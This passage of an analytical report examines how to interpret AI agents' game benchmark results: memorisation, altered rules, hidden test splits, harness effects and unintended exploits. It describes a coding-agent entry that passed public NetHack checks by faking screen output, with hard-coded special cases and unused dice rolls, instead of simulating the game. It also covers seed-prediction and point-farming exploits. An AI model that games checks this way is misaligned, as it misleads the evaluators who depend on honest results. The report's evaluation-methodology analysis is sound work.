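|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | −9.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | +4.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0 |

Two models got clearly worse, and the other four did as well or better. This is hard to reconcile with all six replaying memorised tic-tac-toe positions.

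Disguising a game doesn't rule out recall, because a model may recognise the game and use what it remembers. Rada and Lisý checked the summaries of the models' reasoning for the game's real name. GPT-OSS named tic-tac-toe in 54% of its summaries for the hardest number game and still had the largest drop in performance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in only 26% and played almost perfectly. These percentages are minimums, since a model can recognise a game without naming it.

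NetHack would be much harder to disguise. Even if a tester renamed every monster and replaced every symbol, a dungeon with hunger, prayer and cursed rings would still be recognizable as NetHack.

### Moving to unfamiliar positions

Chess lets a researcher vary how familiar a position is without changing the names or the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) collected 500 positions of each of three kinds. The first kind had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. The second kind came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the third kind, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

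They asked for one move in each position and counted the illegal answers:

| Model | Common positions | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Illegal chess moves are better evidence than bad ones of whether a model recalls or reasons. A random position may be harder to play well, but a bishop moves the same way in every position. A player that had fully learned the rules should therefore break them about equally often in random positions and in any others.

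Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do with more reasoning. More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move by 65% in the randomly placed positions, but the loss was still about three pawns, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in common positions. Nearly half of Claude's illegal moves were answers in invalid notation, but Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they scored the moves in a second notation.

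### Changing the rules

Changing a game's rules is a stronger test of reasoning, because the model's old knowledge of the game becomes wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the rules of Crafter, the small survival game in BALROG. In one example, mining stone yields diamonds and building a table requires two diamonds. In others, cows may attack and lava may be safe to walk on. Software checked that every achievement remained possible.

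GPT-4 played each world nine times, reasoning in writing before each action. Tang and colleagues also trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning program, separately in each world for a million steps. DreamerV3 had never read about Crafter, so its scores show roughly how hard each world is for a player without expectations. The scores use Crafter's original formula.

| Rules changed | GPT-4 | DreamerV3 |
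|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 14.2% |
| Terrain | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Survival | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Requirements for tools and materials | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Terrain and requirements | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Survival and requirements | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| All three | 1.0% | 4.0% |

GPT-4's score fell by seven-eighths in the world where all three kinds of rule changed, but DreamerV3 also lost most of its score there, so that world may just be harder. The world with new survival rules and requirements is more informative because DreamerV3 scored slightly higher there than in ordinary Crafter, while GPT-4 lost more than four-fifths of its score.

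Tang and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the rules of two of the worlds:

| World | Rules not given | Rules given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| New survival rules and requirements | 1.3% | 9.2% |

The gap between the worlds fell from 6.7 points to 2.4. GPT-4 could follow strange rules fairly well once it had them, but it rarely discovered them by playing. The remaining gap may come from GPT-4's old habits or from the strange world being harder to play.

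GPT-4 is far behind current models, but they also have trouble when familiar rules change. *SciGame* (2026) asks models to discover scientific laws, some real and some altered, and finds that familiar knowledge hurts their performance on the altered ones. Four observations are enough to identify many of the real laws but not the altered ones. On one group of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7% in the adaptive version of the test, while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%.

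A tester could alter NetHack too, because its source code is public. The change should affect something agents meet early, since a new rule about the final ritual would almost never come up. For example, eating fresh corpses could make the hero ill, while old ones become safe. The illness should not be fatal, because death is permanent and would end the game before the agent could use what it had learned. The tester could run the ordinary and altered games with and without the new rule in the prompt, which would give the same four conditions as in Crafter.

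### Obscure and new games

Altering a known game measures how well a model can set old knowledge aside, while a game that few people have written about tests whether it can learn with little prior knowledge. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a wilderness card game partly because models are unlikely to have memorised how to play something so obscure. The model gets the rulebook, plays the opening part of the game ten times while taking notes, and is scored on the better of its last two attempts.

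In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported almost no learning, even over 30 attempts. But by October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten attempts than with two. GPT-6 Astra now averages above the median human participant.

Part of Astra's first jump in score came from a card that lets a player avoid much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had also exploited the card, but earlier models had used it without discovering how powerful it was. Epoch AI accepted this as a legitimate strategy but banned the card to measure broader learning, and Astra's published score comes from play without it. Newly built tests are likely to contain more loopholes like this, since few players have had time to find them.

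Researchers can also invent games. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses hidden rules that do not occur in existing games, and some are designed to contradict what an experienced player would expect. It keeps the main rule but changes the visible situation between episodes, so an agent has to apply the rule to new situations and can't just repeat its last winning moves. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger set of 474 games. Language models proposed the rules and wrote the game-specific code within a common framework, because asking them to write games from scratch caused too many errors.

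Results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, which come without instructions, are evidence against the strongest version of the recall argument. Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1% when these games came out. Later in 2026, Astra scored almost 100% on one set of them with a suitable harness. A model that could only repeat guides would have had none for these games. But published games become less novel as people discuss them and companies train on similar ones.

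### Keeping part of the test secret

Keeping a test's details secret helps it stay useful for longer. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI does not publish the game's name, the prompt or the transcripts. This makes it hard for a company to prepare a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test for faults.

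Publishing half of a test and hiding the other half keeps some of the advantages of both public and secret tests. A NetHack contest was split this way, although it tested coding rather than play. *Hunting Zombies* (2026), by David Bau, describes how coding agents tried to rewrite NetHack 5.0, which has 442,901 lines of code, in JavaScript. The contest replays 88 recorded games, half of them secret, and checks after every key press whether the new program draws the same screen as the original.

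An entry called Xeophon was nearly perfect on the public games and far worse on the secret ones. Bau found one reason in a public game where a knight's pony kills a zombie. Xeophon's code produced the correct screen without simulating the fight. It checked specifically for a saddled pony, rolled dice without using the results, and deleted the zombie while it still had both its hit points.

Another entry, lockwo, scored lower overall but had a much smaller gap between its scores on public and secret games. Its developer, Owen Lockwood, had built a tool that compared hidden facts, such as each monster's hit points, with those in the original game. The agent therefore couldn't pass this check by faking the screen and had to write code that calculated the damage.

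The same comparison would work for an agent that plays NetHack. Its developer could tune its notes and helper programs on public seeds, and the tester could then run it on secret ones. A large drop in score would suggest that the developer or the agent had fitted the set-up to particular dungeons. The tester should divide the seeds at random so that the secret dungeons aren't harder, and should replace the secret seeds once developers have used repeated results to adjust their agents. Like all generated dungeons, though, those from secret seeds can't show whether the agent learned its strategy from a guide.

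### Closed book and open book

Comparing play with and without a guide shows whether missing knowledge limits an agent. In July, Epoch AI gave models an experienced player's detailed advice on Earthborne Rangers. With the advice, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives but stayed far below the expert's 20. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models of that time therefore had trouble turning general advice into good moves, the ability that defenders of NetHack want to measure.

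The content of the guide affects what such a comparison measures. *SmartPlay* (2023) gave models a manual for Crafter taken from the paper that introduced the game. Earlier work had found that this text greatly improved GPT-4's play. But the text didn't say how much wood a table needs or how much stone a furnace needs, so the agent still had to find out by trial and error.

A model may remember how to solve a well-known game even when it is tested without a guide. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic text adventures by the company Infocom, once with the official hints and once without. A small difference between the two runs could mean that the hints are hard to use, or that the model already knew the solutions, which people have been publishing for decades.

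NetHack has the same problem. Astra's winning game was open-book. A matching set of games without the source code would show how much looking things up had helped, but not how well Astra plays without knowing NetHack, because nobody can remove what the model has already learned from the wiki. Altering a rule avoids this, because the model can learn the new rule only from the prompt or through play.

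## Checking whether a result survives a change of set-up

An agent's score can depend on a detail of the set-up, such as the wording of one instruction, even when the agent plays without memorised answers. A result is *brittle* if the score changes a lot when the set-up changes in a way that should not affect the ability the test is meant to measure. How an agent manages its food in NetHack, for example, should not depend on whether the prompt asks it to "choose an action" or "select a command". If changing that wording halves the agent's progression, the original score measured something besides good play.

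Luck also affects the average score in any small sample of games. A tester should therefore repeat the original set-up before changing it, to see how much the score varies.

### What to vary

It makes sense to vary the text and software around the game first, because this doesn't change the game's difficulty, and then the game itself. A tester can vary the prompt wording, observation format, harness, memory size, step limit, character role, race, map and opponent, in that order.

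Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MEMO* that small changes to a prompt can reverse the ranking of models in two-player text games. GPT-4o-mini won 0.3% of its games of Briscola, an Italian card game, with the default prompt. It won 30.4% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 45.1% when the prompt asked it to explore several lines of thought. In a negotiation game, the same two changes lowered its win rate from 31.3% to 27.8% and 26.3% respectively. These prompts changed how the model reasoned as well as the wording. A stricter check would paraphrase the prompt while keeping every fact and instruction.

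Checking a result by rewording the prompt can introduce errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared three descriptions of the same bluffing game, and the paper's first version reported zeros for the reworded ones. The log for the reworded prompts lacked the history of earlier rounds, and the analysis software recorded the missing data as 0.0. When a score drops to exactly zero after a change of wording, the tester should read the transcripts before calling the result brittle.

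Observation format can matter as much as wording, as the Craftax scores for grids, pictures and lists showed. Testing every combination of format and harness shows whether an improvement depends on one format. *Agentick* (2026) did this with Qwen models, using a character map or a language description, with or without a harness that prompts for reasoning. The reasoning harness multiplied scores by 3 to 10 in both formats. With the character map, Qwen 3.5 4B's score rose from 0.023 to 0.228.

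*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists separate choices within a harness: how the software builds the prompt, calls tools, interprets replies, retries after errors, summarises the history and decides when to stop. It also cites swings of nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on a small software-repair test. In NetHack, changing only the set of permitted actions nearly tripled average progression in tests by Cupiał and colleagues.

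*Learn2Play Bench* shows that changing the harness can change a model's ranking. Each model's main score is the average of its best results on the benchmark's 20 games. With OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 and came eighth of eleven models. With Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it scored 74.3, which would place it fourth against the other models' OpenCode scores. Claude Opus 5 also improved, from 74.5 with OpenCode to 81.8 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

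To vary memory, a tester could give BALROG's standard agent 8 or 32 past observations instead of 16. The step limit needs a similar check, because it can keep an agent from reaching later parts of a game. The puzzle games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stop an agent that uses five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. The agent then cannot play the later levels, which count for more. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for that level, but this figure does not include what the agent could have earned on later levels.

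Changing the character, race or opponent usually makes the game easier or harder, so a lower score alone doesn't show that an agent is brittle. The tester needs a reference player, such as a bot with fixed rules, and should check whether the agent's score drops far more than the reference player's. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that every finalist's results depended strongly on the character's role. The winning bot had a median score of 5,300 points across roles, but it scored over 30,000 in one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie.

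In StarCraft II, HIMA won 82% of its games as Protoss against Zerg, but 26% across all nine race pairings. *Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests, has agents play StarCraft II as Protoss with instructions written for that race, so its results cannot show whether they could also manage Terran or Zerg.

Wu and Hu tested EpicStar against five styles of built-in AI on two maps that were new to the test, with four matches for each combination of style and map. The 40 matches could show a large overall drop in performance, but four are too few to find a weakness against one style on one map. An agent with an even chance of winning each match would win all four or lose all four one time in eight.

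A tester can also change what the agent sees while keeping the rules the same, as *Learn2Play Bench* does between episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when nothing changed, but by only 2.23 when characters, objects or layouts changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.10 and 3.51. Some weaker agents kept choosing the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

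### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest measured case of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and offers a handful of actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by acting. The games are turn-based, so a model isn't penalised for thinking slowly. At least two of ten people completed each game at their first attempt.

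The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical human needs *h* actions for a level and the agent uses *a*, the agent earns

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Forgetting the rules therefore lowers the score sharply, because the agent needs extra actions to rediscover them.

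ARC Prize tested Astra on a set of unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but the model has to decide what to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing earlier material with a shorter version.

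The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different amounts of reasoning. Astra achieved the first at the "max" setting and the second at "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
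| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap exists at every setting, so the difference in effort does not explain it. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and reasoning turned off than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The "max" run was also cheaper with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 without it.

ARC Prize runs each condition only once, so the small differences in the adapter column mean little, and chance may have contributed to the odd result that "low" did worse than "none" with the standard harness. But chance is unlikely to explain six gaps of at least 35 points in the same direction.

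An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost the record of its earlier moves. With both settings on, the model used about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again each turn.

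### How EBR-bench changed after launch

A memory setting that helps one model can hurt another, as Epoch AI found with EBR-bench, its Earthborne Rangers test. The conversation grows very long over ten playthroughs. When it reaches a set length, called the *compaction threshold*, software summarises it and the agent continues from the summary and its own notes.

The threshold was 250,000 tokens at launch in July 2026. Later that month, Epoch AI raised it to about 90% of each model's context window, then tested five models at both settings. One objective in the game is worth 4.8 percentage points.

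| Model | Change in score with the lower threshold | In objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

Switching between the two thresholds changes the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by 25 points, which is more than five objectives, and neither threshold is fair to both models.

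In August, Epoch AI began running every model at both settings and reporting the better score. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable threshold, but luck can inflate the reported score. If the two settings are equally good, the higher of two noisy averages is expected to exceed the true value by about 0.56 standard errors. In September, Epoch AI returned to 250,000 tokens for all new models except the Claude Fable series, mainly to save money. Older models kept the better of their two results, so they may have a slight advantage on the leaderboard.

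The September update also banned the card that had let Astra avoid much of the game's fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so avoiding it leaves more time for objectives. With the card, Astra scored perfectly in over half its attempts, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page.

Epoch AI reran several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores. It concluded that results from before the ban probably remain comparable. The ban does change which skills the test rewards, since finding an overpowered card is also a kind of learning. Epoch AI plans to keep running new models with the card allowed as a separate condition, which preserves evidence about that ability.

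### Winning by unintended means

Astra's card was within the rules, but other players have won or scored highly by exploiting weaknesses the game's designers never intended.

The bot SWAGGINZZZ won NetHack in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, which anyone who knows the seed can do. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* page, a player had already done this in 2009 to get unlimited wishes. The public server then began to draw its seeds from an unpredictable source.

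*SWAGGINZZZ* recognised the seed instead of predicting it. It used a database of about 100 gigabytes that listed what a Tourist would start with under each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible seeds. It played as a Tourist because that role begins with random amounts of gold, darts and food, which together identify the seed almost uniquely.

Once the bot knew the seed, it could test an action on a private copy of the game before taking it on the server. If the result was bad, the bot walked into a wall, which used up a random number but no game time, and repeated this until a good result was due. It got 90 wishes from a fountain this way. Near the end of the dungeon, it took the Amulet by making a fixed series of jumps without looking at its surroundings, after rejecting all the versions in which it died.

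Changing the seed during play is a good check for this kind of trick. A careful player's chances stay the same, because the new random numbers are no worse on average, but a bot that relies on predicting them fails. If agents can run code, testers should also keep the seed and any saved copy of the current game out of the agents' reach.

Bots can also farm, which means repeating a safe and rewarding action for as long as possible. *MaestroMotif* (2024) notes that an agent can achieve very high NetHack scores by staying on early levels and killing weak monsters. BotHack, which won an older version of the game, relied partly on "pudding farming", which means splitting one monster into many to get an endless supply of items. If an agent's score keeps rising while it stays at the same depth, it is probably farming for points.

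People can also use language models to find weaknesses. In *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, Thacker describes using a model in 2026 to find a software flaw and top a NetHack leaderboard.

Scoring rules can limit how much an agent gains from an exploit. If people take 20 actions to finish a level in ARC-AGI-3 and an agent finds a two-action shortcut, the agent is ten times as efficient. Under the scoring formula it counts as only 1.15 times as efficient, so one lucky discovery cannot make up for several failed levels.

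### Engineering or hidden ability

When changing the harness changes scores a lot, there are two plausible explanations. One is that the scores measure engineering, because people have built their own understanding of the game into the harness. The other is that a weak harness keeps the model from showing an ability it already has.

*ARC-AGI-3* supports the first explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The designers had developed their harnesses on a few public games, and the improvement did not carry over reliably to others. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which requires no skill from a model.

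The same 97.1% also partly supports the second explanation. The paper concludes from it that the model could read the grids and use the controls but lacked a workable strategy.

OpenAI's settings are harder to dismiss as engineering for the test, because they contain nothing about the games and the company uses them in its own products. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allowed general settings that all customers can use but ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

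To help separate the explanations, we can ask whether the harness contains information about the game and whether it improves play in games its designers have not seen. The Provider Adapter adds no game knowledge, and it raised Astra's score on unpublished games, which is strong evidence that the standard harness hid much of what Astra could do. By contrast, when a NetHack library includes a skill called "cross_lava_river", a programmer has supplied part of the solution.

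Changing the harness doesn't always raise a low score. When Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, it also tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex, and none produced a significant improvement. An outside audit still criticised EBR-bench for "under-eliciting", or failing to bring out the models' full ability to learn. Epoch AI accepted that a different design might raise scores, but declined to tell agents when to reorganise their notes, because it considers managing notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

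Using a shared harness to compare models gives them all the same help, but it may suit some models better than others. *Learn2Play Bench* attributes the gains from Codex and Claude Code partly to models having trained with their own company's harness. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) found signs that a harness's effect on a model also depends on the game. In the board game Splendor, changing from OpenCode to Qwen Code helped Qwen 3.8 Max in all six matched set-ups, by about 58 points on average, but helped Qwen 3.8 Flash by only 8. This difference between the models did not appear in the game 7 Wonders. Six set-ups are weak evidence, and the Splendor result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested.

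ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels. The standard result shows what a model does with minimal help, and the adapter result is closer to what a customer would get. PRO-LONG also gives the model a searchable record and programming tools, and ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Checks and signs of failure

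| Change | Sign that the result has failed the check |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt | The score moves by more than it does between repeated runs of the original |
| Show the same information in another format | The agent misjudges positions or objects that it handled correctly before |
| Use another harness | Models change places in the ranking, or the gain appears only in games the harness's designers had seen |
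| Halve and double the memory | One model gains a lot while another loses |
| Double the step limit | The agent that was ahead falls behind |
| Change the character role | The agent loses far more than a fixed-rule bot that makes the same change |
| Change the race | Nearly all the wins come from one pairing |
| Use new maps or dungeons | The agent repeats old routes or menu choices that no longer work |
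| Change the opponent's style | Wins disappear against one style, such as an early attack |
| Reseed the random numbers during play | Success collapses although the game is no harder |
| Score the same games by another measure | Points are high but depth or the number of wins is not |
| Ban the trick behind most of the wins | The score falls to the level of agents that never found it |

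## What a game result says about other work

Few researchers test agents on games because they care about the games. After four Gemini agents beat Minecraft, Faldor and colleagues argued that big software projects and business tasks require the same skills, namely writing code in pursuit of a distant goal and coordinating several agents. An inference of this kind, from a game to other work, needs three premises:

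1. The game calls for some ability, such as planning far ahead.
2. A player that succeeds at the game has that ability.
3. The same ability serves outside the game.

If any one of them is false, even brilliant play is weak evidence about the other work.

### Does the game need the ability?

A full game of NetHack requires planning for food and equipment over tens of thousands of turns, but most benchmark games end much earlier. Average scores therefore mostly measure how well agents survive their first fights.

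Results also depend on the difficulty setting. In the card game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and adds cards along the way, and death ends the run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that on SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test of this game, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest.

The hardest setting of Slay the Spire exposes models that are too cautious. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 struggled in the second half of runs because they had put safety first. This is probably because a player who avoids dangerous fights early on keeps more health but earns fewer of the rewards that make a deck strong enough for later enemies. At the base difficulty, a cautious player can often win anyway,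 so a high score there doesn't show that a model can accept a risk now for an advantage much later.

Benchmark papers usually list the abilities that their games require, and these lists also need checking. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a set of six well-known video games, presents the number puzzle 2048 as a test of spatial reasoning and planning. Random play scored 100.4 on its scale, and six of the 13 models scored within eight points of that, even with the benchmark's harness. Scores this close to random play are weak evidence that a model planned its moves.

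A designer can test whether a game score depends on a particular ability by writing a simple player that lacks it. If a program that looks only one move ahead does as well as the agent, the agent didn't need long-range planning to get its score. In one such test, a player following seven fixed rules matched GPT-4 in NetHack.

### Does success show that the player has it?

Some programs play a hard game extremely well and can do nothing else. One is Amber Eye, which plays Slay the Spire. Its developer, 8e9f, writes in *Amber Eye* that it was trained on a desktop computer for about a month. Its neural network started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned from the results of about 13.8 million games, using methods like those of the chess program AlphaZero. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need nearly 1,600 years to play that many.

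Amber Eye won 90 of 100 games of Slay the Spire at the top difficulty. It searched about 262,000 positions before each move and had no access to the random seed, so it couldn't look up which cards would come next. Another specialised program, AlphaDefect, wins about 80% of its games at a high difficulty setting in Slay the Spire 2, according to an interview by Kaneko (2026), *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*.

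General language models are far behind these programs at the hard settings:

| Player | Game and setting | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amber Eye | original, hardest | 90% |
| Top human players | original, hardest | about 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | original, hardest | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original, hardest | 17% |
| Top human players | sequel, hardest | about 95% |
| AlphaDefect | sequel, Ascension 10 | about 80% |
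| GPT-6 Astra | sequel, hardest | 35% |

These rates come from different conditions. Amber Eye plays only the Ironclad, one of the original game's four characters, and controls the game through a software interface, while SpireClimb requires models to click on the screen. Ninety wins in 100 games is consistent with a true win rate of about 83% to 94%, so Amber Eye may be no better than the best people. But none of this is likely to explain the 70-point gap between Amber Eye and the best language model.

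Craftax, the larger relative of Crafter, is a second example. Cornelisse trained a 14-million-parameter network that earned 71% of the maximum return and reached the sixth dungeon level. Random play was very unlikely to get that far. In 1,000 episodes, an untrained network unlocked only 14 of the game's 67 achievements, so the other 53 required learning. Training took 20 billion steps, equal to 200,000 episodes of the maximum length.

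Craftax scores are a poor measure of general competence. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score in the Craftax tests described earlier was 15.8%, far below the small network's, even though the network can only choose moves in Craftax and Sol can also write software.

Amber Eye can plan by any ordinary definition, since it examines thousands of possible futures before it acts, but it can do this only in Slay the Spire. The three-premise argument can therefore go wrong if "ability" means planning in Slay the Spire in one premise and planning in general in another. Amber Eye clearly has the first ability, which is no use elsewhere, but its wins don't show that it has the general ability that would be useful in other work.

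A narrow system's success can still be good evidence about the method that produced it. Cornelisse describes mastering a game as a way to test learning algorithms that may help with similar problems elsewhere. Luo and colleagues give the example of DreamerV3, which used one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each, so only the method carried over between tasks.

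### Why success means more without training

Defenders of game tests can reply that a win means more when the player has not trained on the game. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of general ability after a success = odds before × P(success | general ability) / P(success | no general ability)

The same win can be strong evidence of general planning ability in one program and no evidence of it in another, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose a program trained on millions of games would win 90% of the time whether or not it could plan in general. Its wins don't change the odds that it can. Suppose also that a model not trained on the game would win 50% of its games if it could plan in general and 5% if it couldn't. One win by that model multiplies the odds that it can plan in general by ten.

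It is hard to establish that a model is untrained in this sense. Its training data probably includes guides to any popular game, and outsiders can't tell whether the company also trained it on the game itself. Epoch AI partly addressed this by testing models on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026 and is covered less in their training data. Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original game's hardest setting, so comparing the two win rates can't establish how much prior knowledge helped. But Mantell and Stewart reasonably take the result as a sign that the scores on the original game did not come from prior knowledge alone.

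Success in several unrelated games is also harder to explain by narrow training. Besides NetHack and Slay the Spire, Astra has repeatedly beaten a top difficulty setting of the poker-themed card game Balatro using numerical tools in Python, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. This list calls for some caution because hobbyists are more likely to publicise a bot that wins than one that loses.

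### Do models that play well also do well elsewhere?

If a game measures a general ability, models that score well on it should also tend to score well on other tests of that ability. *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' results in its games with their results on 20 established benchmarks. Models that did well at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, also tended to do well at maths and coding. Results in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, correlated most closely with results on a language test.

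With only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The comparison covered five games and 20 benchmarks, or 100 pairs, so about five pairs would pass by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark.

The Sokoban correlation may mainly reflect the difference between two generations of models, which would be a simpler explanation. With the benchmark's harness, three of the eight models solved nothing: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. These were also the only three that did not reason at length before answering, and long reasoning helps with maths and coding as well as Sokoban.

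*lmgame-Bench* also tried to predict each game's ranking from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Even the 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the formula had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. If its weights could take any value, such a formula would reach a correlation of about 0.85 on random data. A rule against negative weights would lower that figure, and none of the published weights is negative, but the formula still needs testing on models that weren't used to fit it.

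A larger study would have to deal with the fact that newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A *partial correlation* measures how closely a game score *x* and a work score *y* go together among models of equal general ability *z*:

*r*_xy·z = (*r*_xy − *r*_xz × *r*_yz) / √((1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²))

Suppose that game and work scores have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with a broad index of ability. Controlling for the index, the partial correlation between game and work scores is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. Someone who already knew a model's score on the index would here learn almost nothing more about its work from its game score.

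### Does practice at games improve other work?

Training experiments avoid this problem because they compare the same model before and after training. *lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small versions of Sokoban and Tetris, then tested it on other tasks. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
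| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (buying items in a simulated online shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Practice at Sokoban tripled the model's success at stacking blocks when the problem was given as a layout, but didn't help when the problem was described in words. This looks more like improvement at reading layouts than at planning.

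That explanation doesn't fit the WebShop gain, since shopping has no such layout. But the tests used the same prompt format as the training, so the model may have benefited from practice at acting over several turns in that format. BIRD scores fell, which shows that training on a game can also make a model worse at other tasks.

Reasoning improved more in a second experiment. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards), and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. The table gives average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them in maths. The last column shows scores for models trained to copy 25,000 expert games instead.

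| Model | Before | After self-play | After copying experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 46.1% |
| Octothinker 8B Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-Distill Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 58.3% |

The three models that gained the most were *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two had already been trained to follow instructions, like the models people use, and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

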